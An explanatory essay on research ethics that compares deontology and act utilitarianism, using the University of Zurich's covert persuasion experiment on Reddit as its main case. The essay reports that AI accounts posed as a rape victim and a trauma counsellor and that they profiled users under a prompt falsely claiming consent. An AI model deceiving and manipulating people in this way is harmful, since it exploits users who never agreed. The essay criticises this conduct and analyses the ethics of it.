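# Deontology and act utilitarianism as frameworks for ethical guidance on research

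## What ethical guidance on research is, and what the two theories say

Research ethics is the branch of applied ethics about what researchers may study and how they may treat people in the process. Most advice in the field draws on two kinds of moral theory. Deontologists hold that people have duties and rights regardless of the results, so a study can be wrong even when it does a great deal of good. Consequentialists hold that only the value of outcomes makes an act right or wrong. Under act utilitarianism, the most direct version of consequentialism, a researcher ought to take whichever available action produces the most well-being overall.

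A careful researcher can often satisfy both theories. Trouble starts when a question is worth asking but the best way to answer it involves doing something to people that they have not agreed to. In 2024, a team at the University of Zurich wanted to know how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can change people's minds. Many earlier experiments had relied on paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and the team doubted that results from such artificial settings would carry over to ordinary life (*Can AI Change Your View?*, 2025). On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that shifts their view. The team had to decide whether to run AI accounts there without telling anyone.

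The researchers ran the experiment on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025. For some of the posts, a second model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. By the team's count, 18 percent of the personalised comments won a delta, against 3 percent of comments by human users. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from the experiment's accounts and found that 43 percent claimed an identity or personal experience. The invented personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

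After the forum's moderators told users about the study in April 2025, people argued largely about what kind of reason could justify it. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but they thought the topic was important enough to make the study crucial anyway, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university at first defended publication on similar grounds, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal. A moderator replied that the team had manipulated members without asking, and called that "a line we cannot accept being crossed." Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, also argued from consequences, but against the study. She worried that people would stop trusting the forum and that it would no longer serve its purpose.

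### Which questions to study, and how

Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020) distinguish two uses of ethical guidance in *Case Study*, a paper about ethics in natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language). Guidance can help people decide which topics merit attention and how to work on a topic.

The Reddit dispute was about how the research was done. The moderators had helped with other studies when researchers approached them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments on much the same question as the Zurich study. Every participant gave informed consent, and two review bodies approved the experiments. The researchers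 did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but everyone knew they were in a study, which the Zurich team had wanted to avoid. Asking for consent can therefore weaken a study scientifically, and someone has to decide whether to accept that.

Several people have a say in that decision, starting with the researchers. At Zurich, an ethics committee, which reviews research before it starts, had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The team's write-up describes the study as approved by the committee. The university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments were only recommendations and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

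Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, describe what such committees normally do. Before a study recruits anyone, the committee checks that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable in light of the benefits, and that ordinary people can understand the consent forms. In the United States, where the usual name is institutional review board, a committee can waive consent if four conditions hold:

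- the study carries no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare;
- the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise;
- participants get further information afterwards where that is appropriate.

Committees like these are much more common in North America than elsewhere, and disciplinary associations often offer guidance too.

Funders add requirements of their own, and conferences have become a major source of rules in computer science. The code of ethics for NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, covers both what researchers study and how they conduct their research. The organisers refuse research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. They also require researchers to pay participants at least the local minimum hourly rate, and to ask for explicit consent before building a dataset from real people's data or explain why they could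 not. In the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers, the organisers describe the process as non-punitive and say they reject papers for gross violations only in rare situations.

USENIX, which runs a large computer security conference, has stricter paperwork rules. Every paper for 2026 must include an ethics appendix, and the chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. According to guideline wording in University of Edinburgh teaching slides, authors should justify both the decision to go ahead with the research and the decision to publish it. They may weigh harms against benefits, show that they avoided violating anyone's rights, or do both.

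Journals usually get involved only after the research is done. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that, after extensive complaints, one team retracted a paper that used Reddit posts, although they had stated in it that they had ethical approval.

### What the theories hold

Consequentialists judge a choice solely by the states of affairs it brings about, so they have to say which states of affairs are good. Utilitarians judge states of affairs by everyone's total well-being. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, in effect defines an act as right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have led to more total well-being.

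He also pictures the comparison as a list of the acts available at the moment of choice, A1, A2, A3 and so on. For each act A, W(A) is the whole world that would result from it, including its distant future, and U is the total well-being in a world. A is right if and only if U(W(A)) ≥ U(W(B)) for every alternative B. If one act would result in more well-being than any other, it is obligatory and all the others are wrong. If several tie for the most well-being, the agent may pick any of them.

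The Zurich team's options might have included the covert experiment, an experiment with volunteers, an analysis of old forum posts, and no study at all. An act utilitarian has to count each option's effects on everyone's well-being, however distant in time, and nothing else. She would consider the users who felt betrayed, but also voters who might one day benefit from better defences against automated propaganda. She would count the breach of the forum's rules only for its effects on people's well-being.

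Rule utilitarians also start from well-being, but they apply the test to sets of rules. On Eggleston's definition, an act is right when it fits a set of rules whose general acceptance would produce at least as much well-being as that of any other set. A rule utilitarian would therefore ask what would happen if researchers everywhere felt free to experiment secretly on online communities whenever they thought the topic mattered enough. She might well condemn the Zurich experiment even if that experiment alone did more good than harm.

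In the most familiar versions of deontology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, some choices are wrong however good their effects, and a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm. Some deontologists emphasize the duties of the person acting, such as a parent's duty to care for her child, while others start from the rights of the person acted upon.

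### How one person's right becomes another person's duty

The standard analysis of how rights relate to duties goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the definition: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Because the duty is owed to a particular person, an employer who withholds wages not only does something bad but also wrongs the worker, who has standing to complain. Some claims come from agreements, as the claim to wages does, while others hold against everyone without any agreement, such as a child's claim not to be abused.

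A person who holds a claim can often waive it. A homeowner who invites a neighbour in waives, for that visit, the claim that the neighbour stay out. Informed consent works the same way. If a forum member has a claim that nobody experiment on her, every researcher has a duty to her not to do so. She can release a researcher from that duty by agreeing to the experiment, but benefits to other people do not release him. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst made a related point in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She said that people who take part in a study provide a service, so researchers must inform them about the risks even when the risks are low.

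On the familiar deontological view, a person may not break such a duty even to reduce the number of times that others break theirs. Suppose the Zurich team had known for certain that their experiment would push Reddit into adopting better detection tools, and that the tools would stop a hundred secret persuasion campaigns by other people. (The team did argue that platforms must build such tools.) Someone who wants as little deception in the world as possible should go ahead. That person is still a consequentialist, but one who counts respect for rights among the goods to promote. The deontologist would refuse, because she has a duty not to deceive the people in this experiment.

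Critics find this paradoxical, because if using people is bad, more of it should be worse. Some deontologists reply that wrongs to different people do not add up to a bigger wrong, since nobody suffers the total. But anyone who says that harms to different people never add up will struggle to explain why saving five lives is better than saving one.

### One verdict, two reasons

Deontologists and consequentialists may still agree about most cases. Prabhumoye and colleagues give the example of racially biased hiring in academia. A deontologist condemns it because it violates the human right to equal treatment regardless of race, and a consequentialist because it reduces intellectual diversity and so holds back academic creativity.

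The reasons differ in what could overturn them. If a university somehow showed that its biased hiring had not reduced its intellectual diversity, the consequentialist would have to point to other effects, probably many, such as the harm to the candidates it turned away. The deontologist could keep the same argument.

Both theories can also support informed consent, but for different reasons. In the *Two ethical frameworks* section of Bit by Bit, Matthew Salganik notes that a consequentialist can support consent because it protects participants from research that balances risks and benefits badly, while a deontologist supports it because researchers have a duty to respect people's autonomy. If a study carried no risk, a pure consequentialist might therefore drop the requirement, while a pure deontologist might keep it. A similar disagreement arose at Zurich, where the university appealed to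 minimal risk and the moderators did not think that low risk settled the matter.

### Judging an act and deciding what to do

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Critics of act utilitarianism often complain that nobody could live by it, because working out all the effects of every option would take too long and people would bias their estimates in their own favor. Eggleston explains that contemporary defenders tend to concede much of this, but answer that act utilitarianism is the correct criterion even though it is a poor procedure. The best procedure for a person is the one that would produce the most well-being if she used it. For most people, that is probably something like ordinary morality, in which they value honesty and promises for their own sake and feel guilty when they are dishonest or break a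 promise.

An act utilitarian can therefore tell researchers to always ask for consent, so a firm rule in a conference handbook is weak evidence about which theory its writers accept. Act and rule utilitarians can still disagree about particular cases. Suppose a researcher skips consent, relying on her own calculation, and the study does more good than anything else she could have done. A rule utilitarian who thinks the best rules require consent will say that the researcher acted wrongly. An act utilitarian has to say that the act was right, but can add that the researcher decided recklessly and that nobody should copy her.

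Given this distinction, act utilitarianism is not shown to be false if researchers cannot calculate all the effects of a study. Their difficulty shows that it is a bad decision procedure, which most of its defenders already grant. But researchers ask for guidance because they have something to decide, and if they cannot apply the theory's criterion, they still need a method.

Prabhumoye and colleagues recommend that researchers follow duties partly because the core of a duty does not vary with the situation, while act utilitarianism (which they call "action-based") requires evaluating the full consequences of every action. Is that a good reason to base research guidance on duties?

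## The case for basing guidance on duties and rights

Deontologists' main argument for duties concerns what an experimenter does to the person in the experiment. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a well-known version of it in the late 1960s. Ease of use is a fairly weak reason to prefer duties, because a rule can be easy to follow and still be bad. Most deontologists would defend duties even if people found them hard to apply.

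### Treating a person as a thing

In 1966 the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher described 22 experiments in which researchers had told people too little about the risks, or had not told them they were in an experiment. Jonas took up the issue at a conference two years later. According to Palmieri, in *Treating the Body as a Thing*, Jonas's main objection was that an experimenter makes the subject "a passive thing merely to be acted on", a sample that stands in for other people. He was less troubled that experimenters use people as means, since people do that to each other all the time.

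The US President's Council on Bioethics discussed Jonas's comparison of the research subject with a conscripted soldier (*Sixth Meeting*, 2002). The soldier serves other people's ends and has to follow orders, but he still acts and understands himself to be acting. A research subject may have nothing to do except let someone give her a substance and measure what happens.

Jonas didn't think permission alone could fix this. He called even an appeal for volunteers "semi-conscription", because doctors have moral authority and patients want to please the people they depend on. On his view, a subject stops being a thing only if she adopts the aim of the research as her own, so that "it is the subject's as well as the researcher's cause". She has to understand the study, choose freely, and want it to succeed. The Zurich experiment falls far short of this standard, since people who did not know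 about it could not share its aim.

The standard also sets an order for recruitment. Researchers should volunteer first, then seek healthy people who are educated and highly motivated. They should turn to sick people last, and only for research on the disease those people have. Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the council, remarked that this is almost the reverse of what usually happens, because patients are conveniently at hand.

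Research would go more slowly under such rules. Jonas accepted that, writing that "progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment". He thought that people alive today would wrong their descendants by leaving them a plundered planet, but not by failing to cure arthritis in time for them. Act utilitarians disagree because they must count all the suffering of someone who has arthritis for ten extra years, whether or not anybody owed her a cure.

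Janet Rowley, another member of the council, objected that Jonas had overlooked patients who want to be in experiments. Her colleagues' cancer and leukemia patients who had tried every standard treatment often asked for something new themselves. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo answered that Jonas did not count it as experimentation when a doctor tries a new therapy after the proven ones have failed. Meilaender was less reassured and said that "nobody is handier than the desperate man".

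Rebecca Dresser added evidence from a set of early cancer trials in which participants had about a 4 to 6 percent chance of a direct benefit, which might only mean that a tumor shrank. Many of them still believed the trial would help them. These patients had signed consent forms, but it is doubtful that they had adopted the researchers' aim, or even understood it. Jonas's worry applies to them, but his remedy is harder to accept because, taken literally, it would also exclude a well-informed volunteer who takes part for the money and doesn't care about the result.

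### Ends, means and side constraints

Jonas was drawing on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Kant's reasoning, according to *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, is that people have intrinsic worth because they can decide rationally which ends to pursue. Anyone who respects that worth has a duty to respect their choices.

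The word "merely" is important because people can agree, for their own reasons, to be used as a means. For example, a patient uses her surgeon to get well, and the surgeon uses the patient to earn a living. Foster (2001), in *The ethics of medical research on humans*, discusses a surgeon who wants to know whether mastectomy or lumpectomy is better for early breast cancer. If she assigns the operations at random, she may seem to be using each patient to answer her own question. Foster replies, drawing on the work of the surgeon Michael Baum, that since the surgeon doesn't know which operation is better, random assignment gives each patient a 50 percent chance of the better one, and she can't honestly promise more by choosing in any other way.

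Baum's reply answers the charge that trial patients get worse care, but a Kantian would still want the surgeon to tell them that chance will select their operation. The same issue arises in a newer kind of trial, in which researchers first enroll patients in a long-running study that collects data about their health. When a new treatment comes along, they offer it to a random selection of these patients. The rest become the comparison group without being asked. This gives the researchers a larger and more representative sample, and a patient in the comparison group may lose nothing medically. But *TwiC or treat?* argues on Kantian grounds that respect for rational agents requires a reasonably complete description of the research, which the comparison patients never receive.

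The philosopher Robert Nozick made this idea more exact in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued that rights are side constraints on action. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes one person's rights as the boundary conditions on what another may do. An act utilitarian compares the results of every available act. Someone who accepts side constraints first rules out any act that would violate a person's rights. She may then pursue any goal through the remaining acts, including doing as much good as possible. For her, no benefit is large enough to outweigh a violation.

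Nozick based the constraints on the fact that people lead separate lives. A person may sensibly put up with pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because she gets both the pain and the benefit. Nozick argued that a society cannot make the same kind of trade, because it consists only of different individuals, with no larger being to enjoy the benefit. When researchers harm one person for the sake of others, she bears the loss and other people gain.

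This explains why a total might not settle the matter, but it doesn't establish which rights people have. Nozick based rights on people's ability to give their lives meaning by guiding them with plans. Teaching notes from Pomona College describe his arguments as suggestive but thin, which seems fair. Two people who agree that rights are side constraints could still disagree about whether a Reddit user has a right not to debate a machine that she mistakes for a person.

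### The universal law test

Kant also offered a way to test a plan before acting on it. Prabhumoye, Boldt and their co-authors call it the generalization principle and apply it to language technology. The test considers an action together with the reasons for it, which Kant called a maxim. In the negative form, which Prabhumoye and colleagues find clearer, doing action A for reasons R is unethical if and only if a world in which everyone did A for R would contradict R.

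Their simplest example is a person who signs contracts and breaks them whenever that is convenient. Her plan works only if the other party believes she will keep her word. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe a signature and there would be no point in signing, so her plan depends on other people not acting as she does.

The plagiarism example has more parts. A leading conference does not check submissions for plagiarism, because the organizers trust researchers to be honest. A researcher decides to submit a plagiarized paper for three reasons:

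- R1: She believes she won't get caught, because the conference doesn't use detection software.
- R2: The publication would add 100 citations to her profile.
- R3: The citations would improve her chances of getting a job.

Now suppose that every researcher who wants a better profile does the same. Each gains 100 citations, as in R2. But employers compare candidates with each other, so no one gains an advantage if everyone has the extra 100 citations. Her chances of getting a job do not improve, which contradicts R3, and the plagiarism is therefore unethical.

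The conclusion is surely right, but this route to it proves too much. Imagine an honest researcher who writes a good paper because she wants 100 citations and a better chance of a job. If all her competitors did likewise, her advantage would disappear in exactly the same way, and nobody thinks she has done anything wrong. R1 is a better place to look for the contradiction. The conference leaves its submissions unchecked because the organizers trust people, and they would hardly go on trusting people if everyone plagiarized. They would start checking, and the plagiarist would get caught. The honest researcher's plan doesn't depend on anyone's misplaced trust, so this version of the argument leaves her alone. (It also shows how much depends on which reasons one writes down, which is why critics doubt that the test is determinate.)

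Prabhumoye and colleagues also apply the test to products. Suppose developers release a question-answering system that doesn't warn users when an answer is unreliable. They do so because users don't know the answer and will trust what they read. If every such system worked like this, users would stop trusting any of them, and the developers' reason would no longer hold. The paper recommends systems that arrive at an answer through explicit steps, such as following links in a database of facts, so that users can see where the answer came from.

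The argument relies on a prediction about how users would react, but a Kantian uses that prediction differently from a rule utilitarian. The rule utilitarian asks how much well-being people would lose if everyone acted this way, while the Kantian asks whether the plan could still work. If it couldn't, the person who acts on it is making an exception of herself, and the Kantian can object without showing that her one act does any damage.

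The Zurich experiment probably fails the test too. If every research team with an important question ran secret accounts on forums, users would suspect any stranger of being part of an experiment, and researchers could no longer study unsuspecting users.

### Two conditions for informed consent

Prabhumoye and colleagues pair this abstract test with a more concrete duty, respect for autonomy, which they explain through informed consent. Suppose that A proposes to do X to B, where X would normally infringe B's right to govern herself. A has B's informed consent if two conditions hold:

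1. B knows enough of the relevant facts to understand what X is and what is likely to follow from it.
2. B herself decides, on the basis of this information, to let A do X.

*Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* explains that the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research principles, requires disclosure, comprehension and voluntariness for consent. The main difference from Prabhumoye and colleagues' account is that the report makes freedom from pressure a separate requirement, while they have to fit it into the idea that B "herself" decides. Jonas's nervous patient, who agrees because she wants to please her doctor, shows why it helps to state this requirement explicitly.

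Translation software can also raise problems of consent, though less obviously. Prabhumoye and colleagues start with a human interpreter. Normally only the speaker herself may speak for her, but if she doesn't know the language, she can let an interpreter do so. She usually doesn't sign anything, but she assumes that the interpreter will convey what she says, and she consents only to that. If a sentence has no good equivalent, the interpreter should tell her before departing from it.

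Someone who uses a translation system likewise lets it speak for her. Suppose she writes in English to a Japanese schoolteacher and addresses the teacher as "Ms." The usual Japanese counterpart is the ending "-san", but this would be disrespectful to a teacher, for whom the right ending is "-sensei". If the system can't work out from the context which to use, it may produce an insult in her name. She has agreed to a translation, but she doesn't know that there is a choice to make, so she lacks the information that the first condition requires. She also hasn't made the choice herself, as the second condition requires, because the software has in effect made it for her.

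A general warning that "translations may contain errors" would not help her much, because she still wouldn't know where the problem is. The paper proposes that the software show her several versions and explain what each implies, or ask her a question. Hindi, for instance, has different words for a maternal and a paternal aunt, so the software could ask which aunt she means. When it can't produce a translation with reasonable confidence, it should ask her to rephrase.

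Some evidence suggests that users misjudge these systems. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 45 percent of participants expected to be able to use machine translations without editing them, but the output did not meet that expectation. Only 6 percent expected the output to be useless, but 28 percent thought it was useless after reading it. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, so the numbers are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A user who rarely sees a mistake has even less reason to suspect one, and she still can't read the message sent under her name.

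Informing people about a study can also be worthwhile when researchers are not asking for their consent. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* points out that many people want to know that they are in a study even when a committee has waived the consent requirement. Telling them shows respect for them as people with their own perspectives and preferences.

### Possible consent and actual consent

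Kant's own words fit modern consent rules less neatly than this suggests. He says a false promise is wrong because the other person could not possibly agree to it. Research rules require actual agreement. *Beyond competence* recalls that the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, an international treaty, forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone "without his free consent". When a doctor keeps a few drops of blood left over from a patient's routine test and uses them in a harmless study, the patient could certainly have consented. If Kant requires only that consent be possible, it is hard to see why anyone has to ask her.

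A Kantian can reply that people can't consent to something they don't know is happening. A lender can't agree to a false promise of repayment, because if he knew it was false, he wouldn't be making a loan. Similarly, a Reddit user can't agree to an experiment that works only while she is unaware of it. To make her agreement possible, the researchers have to tell her and let her refuse, which more or less amounts to asking for her actual consent. This reply is strong where deception is involved, but weaker for the leftover blood, since that study would work just as well if the patient knew.

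For such cases the Kantian needs to go back to why consent matters at all. If people have worth because they can choose their own ends, then it matters who makes the decision, not only whether the patient would accept it. A researcher who correctly guesses that the patient would say yes has still made a decision that belonged to her. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* quotes the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman, who similarly derived consent from each person's right "to be treated as a person". This seems to be the better reply, but it means that the duty to ask comes from Kant's general view of persons and can't be derived from his remark about false promises alone. It also has a drawback, because Kantians who take people's authority over their own lives this seriously tend to oppose overruling a volunteer for her own good.

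If a patient with advanced dementia is unable to decide about taking part in research, a relative may try to work out what she would have wanted. According to *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research*, this search for her hypothetical preferences implicitly acknowledges the right at stake. Possible consent has a natural role here, as a substitute when actual consent can't be obtained. Jonas would not have allowed this substitution for unconscious patients. He held that researchers must never use them, because "utter helplessness demands utter protection".

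### Three reasons for choosing deontology

Prabhumoye and colleagues give three reasons for working with deontology. They find it convincing in its own right, because it sets out robust duties and rights that protect the value of every person. They also value universal rules because they provide researchers with stable recommendations. Finally, they think deontology fits well with the rule of law, the principle that everyone is subject to the same laws.

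The appeal to the value of each person is the most important of these, and Jonas, Kant and Nozick all argue for it. In the analogy with law, a state under the rule of law doesn't suspend a citizen's rights whenever an official thinks the results would be better. Likewise, under guidance based on duties and rights, a famous laboratory with a promising project has to ask for consent just as a student does, and participants can know in advance what researchers may do to them. Prabhumoye and colleagues contrast this with "shifting standards to effect a certain outcome".

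The analogy with the rule of law supports having general rules that bind everyone, but it does not show that those rules rest on duties rather than on their good effects. Act utilitarians also hold everyone to one standard, although the acts it requires vary with the circumstances. Rule utilitarians can support the same published rules, on the ground that people are better off when they can rely on them.

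Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that where no clear duties or rights exist yet, as with the duties of autonomous AI systems, it might be better to look at the effects of different guidelines than to rely on deontology. They also concede that deontologists have no single standard set of rules.

### Ross's list of duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross offered a list of duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He agreed with Kant that consequences are not the only thing that matters, but he rejected the idea that certain duties have no exceptions. He also saw no reason why every duty should come from one principle. A person may have a duty to do one thing because she promised to do it, and another because she has wronged somebody and should make up for it. Ross couldn't reduce either reason to the other.

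His duties are as follows, with an example from research for each:

- **Fidelity**, or keeping promises, including implicit ones: keeping the answers to a survey confidential.
- **Reparation** for wrongs one has done: paying for the care of someone whom a careless study injured.
- **Gratitude** for what others have done for us: sending the results to the people who gave up their time.
- **Justice**, by which Ross means happiness in proportion to merit: giving a junior colleague credit for her discovery.
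- **Beneficence**, or making others better off: looking for a treatment that patients need.
- **Self-improvement**: learning enough statistics to run the study well.
- **Non-maleficence**, or not injuring others: leaving out a dangerous procedure.

Ross regarded the duty not to injure as distinct from beneficence and generally more binding. He did not claim that his list of duties was complete, and it doesn't mention consent, which is a noticeable gap for research. The duty of fidelity could fill part of this gap. Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes not to lie, so the Zurich team's use of an invented trauma counsellor would breach that duty even though the team had promised the forum's users nothing. But a researcher who secretly observes people without lying to them breaks no promise, so it would be simpler to add respect for autonomy as a separate duty.

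Ross called these prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make the act one's duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. One's actual duty depends on the act as a whole. Ross compared this with gravity, which always tends to move one body toward another, though a body's actual path depends on all the forces on it. Similarly, a promise always counts in favor of keeping it, but weightier considerations can override it.

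Suppose a researcher has promised confidentiality, and a participant tells her about a plan to hurt someone. As Ross describes Kant's view, the duty to keep a promise allows no exception for the sake of relieving distress. Ross would let her break the promise if the danger were serious enough, but she should still feel some compunction, and she would owe the participant something to make up for it.

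Ross gave an example to show how this differs from utilitarianism. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for her, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and the acts are otherwise equal in value. A utilitarian has to say that one should break the promise, while Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it.

Utilitarians answer that the acts are never otherwise equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in each other and breaking one weakens it. If the gain in trust is x and the loss is y, keeping the promise is worth 1,000 + x and breaking it is worth 1,001 − y. Ross replied that the immediate benefit of breaking the promise could instead be 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as you like. Subtracting the loss of trust leaves 1,000 + x + z, which exceeds the value of keeping the promise by z. The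 utilitarian must again say that one should break the promise, for the sake of z alone. Ross also imagined two dying men alone together, whose actions could not affect anyone's trust in promises, and thought that a promise between them would still bind.

A committed utilitarian can accept these conclusions and say that our feelings about promises are just useful habits. Ross had no proof against that, but he thought that the considered moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, as observations are the data of science, and that one shouldn't reject them to save a theory.

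As guidance on research, Ross's view is more plausible than a set of duties without exceptions, but less definite. His duties always count, but which of them prevails depends on the case, and he knew of no general rule for weighing them. He said that the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services carry a great deal of weight, and otherwise left the decision to a careful and fallible judgment of the circumstances. Prabhumoye and colleagues say that duties at their core do not depend on the situation. Ross could agree about the list of duties, but not about the verdicts on particular studies. Two members of an ethics committee could accept all his duties and still vote differently on the same study.

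Ross thought utilitarians were no better off. G. E. Moore, the utilitarian he had most in mind, counted both knowledge and pleasure as good in themselves but had no rule for weighing one against the other. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure avoids that difficulty but has to deal with what Ross called the "infinite variety" of the effects of our actions.

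## The case for judging each research decision by its consequences

Act utilitarians can answer Ross's worry about the infinite variety of effects without claiming to foresee them all. A researcher choosing between two studies can ask what might happen in each case, how likely each outcome is, and how good or bad it would be for everyone. She then picks the study that looks better on balance. People decide whether to take a job abroad in roughly the same way.

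Eggleston describes two ways of arguing that only well-being counts. Most well-known utilitarians have preferred the one that begins with conflicts between people. Suppose some commuters want a wider road and the people who live beside it don't. Each person has a claim, which is stronger the more she stands to gain or lose. When a decision affects many people, we add up the claims on each side. Anyone who settles every conflict in favor of the side with more at stake will produce the most total well-being, although she never set out to maximize anything.

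The other argument starts with what makes a state of affairs good. If only well-being does, if a larger total of well-being is always better, and if an act is right when its results are at least as good as those of any alternative, then act utilitarianism follows.

The argument from conflicts is more useful for research because it answers the complaint that utilitarians care about totals rather than people. A patient who will die unless a drug arrives next year is as much a person as the volunteer in the drug trial, but nobody on the committee is thinking about the patient because she hasn't signed a consent form. Critics will mainly object to adding people's claims together, since they doubt that many small claims can outweigh one large one.

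### The formula

The definition of act utilitarianism given earlier compared the worlds that different acts would actually bring about. Researchers don't know which world they will get. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, therefore give a version that allows for uncertainty. In slightly different notation, the expected well-being of an action *a* is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

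The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if one takes action *a*, and U(o) is the total well-being in it, which is everyone's individual well-being added together:

U(o) = w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)

An act utilitarian calculates the expected value of each available action and chooses the action with the highest. In an example from *Types of Utilitarianism*, a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives in expectation, while a 50 percent chance of saving 150 lives is worth 75. One should therefore take the 10 percent chance, even though it will probably save nobody.

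The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" doesn't fit this formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an act can make most people happier and still do more harm than good, if the rest lose much more than the majority gains. A drug that slightly relieves nine patients and kills the tenth benefits the greatest number, but an act utilitarian would keep it off the market.

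It also matters whether we judge an act by its expected or its actual results. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the hypothetical example of a patient with a permanently runny nose. The only treatment has a 1 percent chance of curing her and otherwise kills her. Her doctor gives it to her anyway, and it works. The doctor did the best thing for her if we judge him by what happened, but he was appallingly reckless if we judge him by what anyone could have expected.

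J. J. C. Smart, defending utilitarianism in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), suggested using different words for the two judgments. He called an act "right" if it in fact has the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to, given the evidence and allowing for how good or bad each result would be. Suppose a trial has a 90 percent chance of turning out slightly better than the alternatives and a 10 percent chance of killing fifty volunteers. It will probably turn out best, but running it would be irrational because the possible harm is so much greater than the likely benefit.

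A committee that meets before a study starts can only ask whether the study is rational in this sense. Whether to praise or blame the researchers afterwards is a separate question, because praise and blame have their own effects. Smart imagines a man who pulls a drowning stranger out of a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and finds that he has saved Hitler. The rescue was wrong in Smart's sense, but we should still praise the man, because we want people to rescue each other. Similarly, if a volunteer dies through bad luck in a carefully run trial, punishing the team might only discourage others from running trials.

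### What counts as well-being

The formula doesn't specify what *w* measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into three kinds of theory. Hedonists count a person's pleasant experiences minus her unpleasant ones. Desire theorists, also called preference theorists, hold that her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows she has got it. Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for her in themselves, typically including happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement.

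Smart thought that these disagreements seldom matter in practice. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, held that a children's game is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. But people who enjoy poetry are less likely to get bored with it, and it may make them more useful to others, so even Bentham had reason to encourage it. Smart's exception was a future in which people go home from work and stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains with electrodes. A hedonist would have to call that society satisfactory if it had no bad side effects, and Smart could see why others would hesitate.

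Secret experiments are a more ordinary exception. Suppose that a Reddit user in the Zurich experiment never found out that she had been arguing with a machine. A hedonist would say that the deception itself did not harm her, and she may even have enjoyed the conversation. A preference theorist would say that the researchers made her worse off if she wanted to talk only to human beings. An objective-list theorist who counts autonomy as a good would also say that she lost something. Utilitarians can therefore disagree about how bad a successful deception is before they estimate any probabilities, and hedonists have the weakest grounds for objecting to it.

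Act utilitarians agree more about whose well-being to include. Eggleston stresses that any being capable of well-being counts, human or not, including laboratory mice.

### An invented example

Suppose an ethics committee is considering an extra round of review for the trial of a new treatment. In this made-up example, the treatment would prevent 400 deaths a year, and the extra review would delay it by six months, so 200 people would die who could have lived. The review would also save the lives of 2 participants. If we treat every death as an equal loss and ignore everything else, the committee should skip the review, because it would lead to 198 more deaths than it would prevent.

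Now suppose the committee has forgotten that a trial that goes badly wrong will cause a scandal. People will stop trusting doctors and refuse treatments they need, and 30,000 of them will die as a result. The extra review lowers the chance of such a scandal by one percentage point, which saves 0.01 × 30,000 = 300 lives in expectation, enough to reverse the verdict.

| Effect of the extra review | Ignoring trust | Counting trust |
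|---|---|---|
| Participants saved | 2 | 2 |
| Expected lives saved by making a scandal less likely | not counted | 300 |
| Patients who die because of the delay | 200 | 200 |
| Net expected lives saved | −198 | +102 |

The committee applied the same moral views in both columns and only added a consequence that it had left out. The review breaks even if it lowers the chance of a scandal by 198 ÷ 30,000, or 0.66 of a percentage point. If it lowered the chance by only half a point, it would save 152 lives in expectation and lose 200, so the committee should skip it, though it may be hard to tell a reduction of half a point from one of a whole point. Act utilitarians are therefore not committed in advance to either more review or less.

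### Fairness in machine learning

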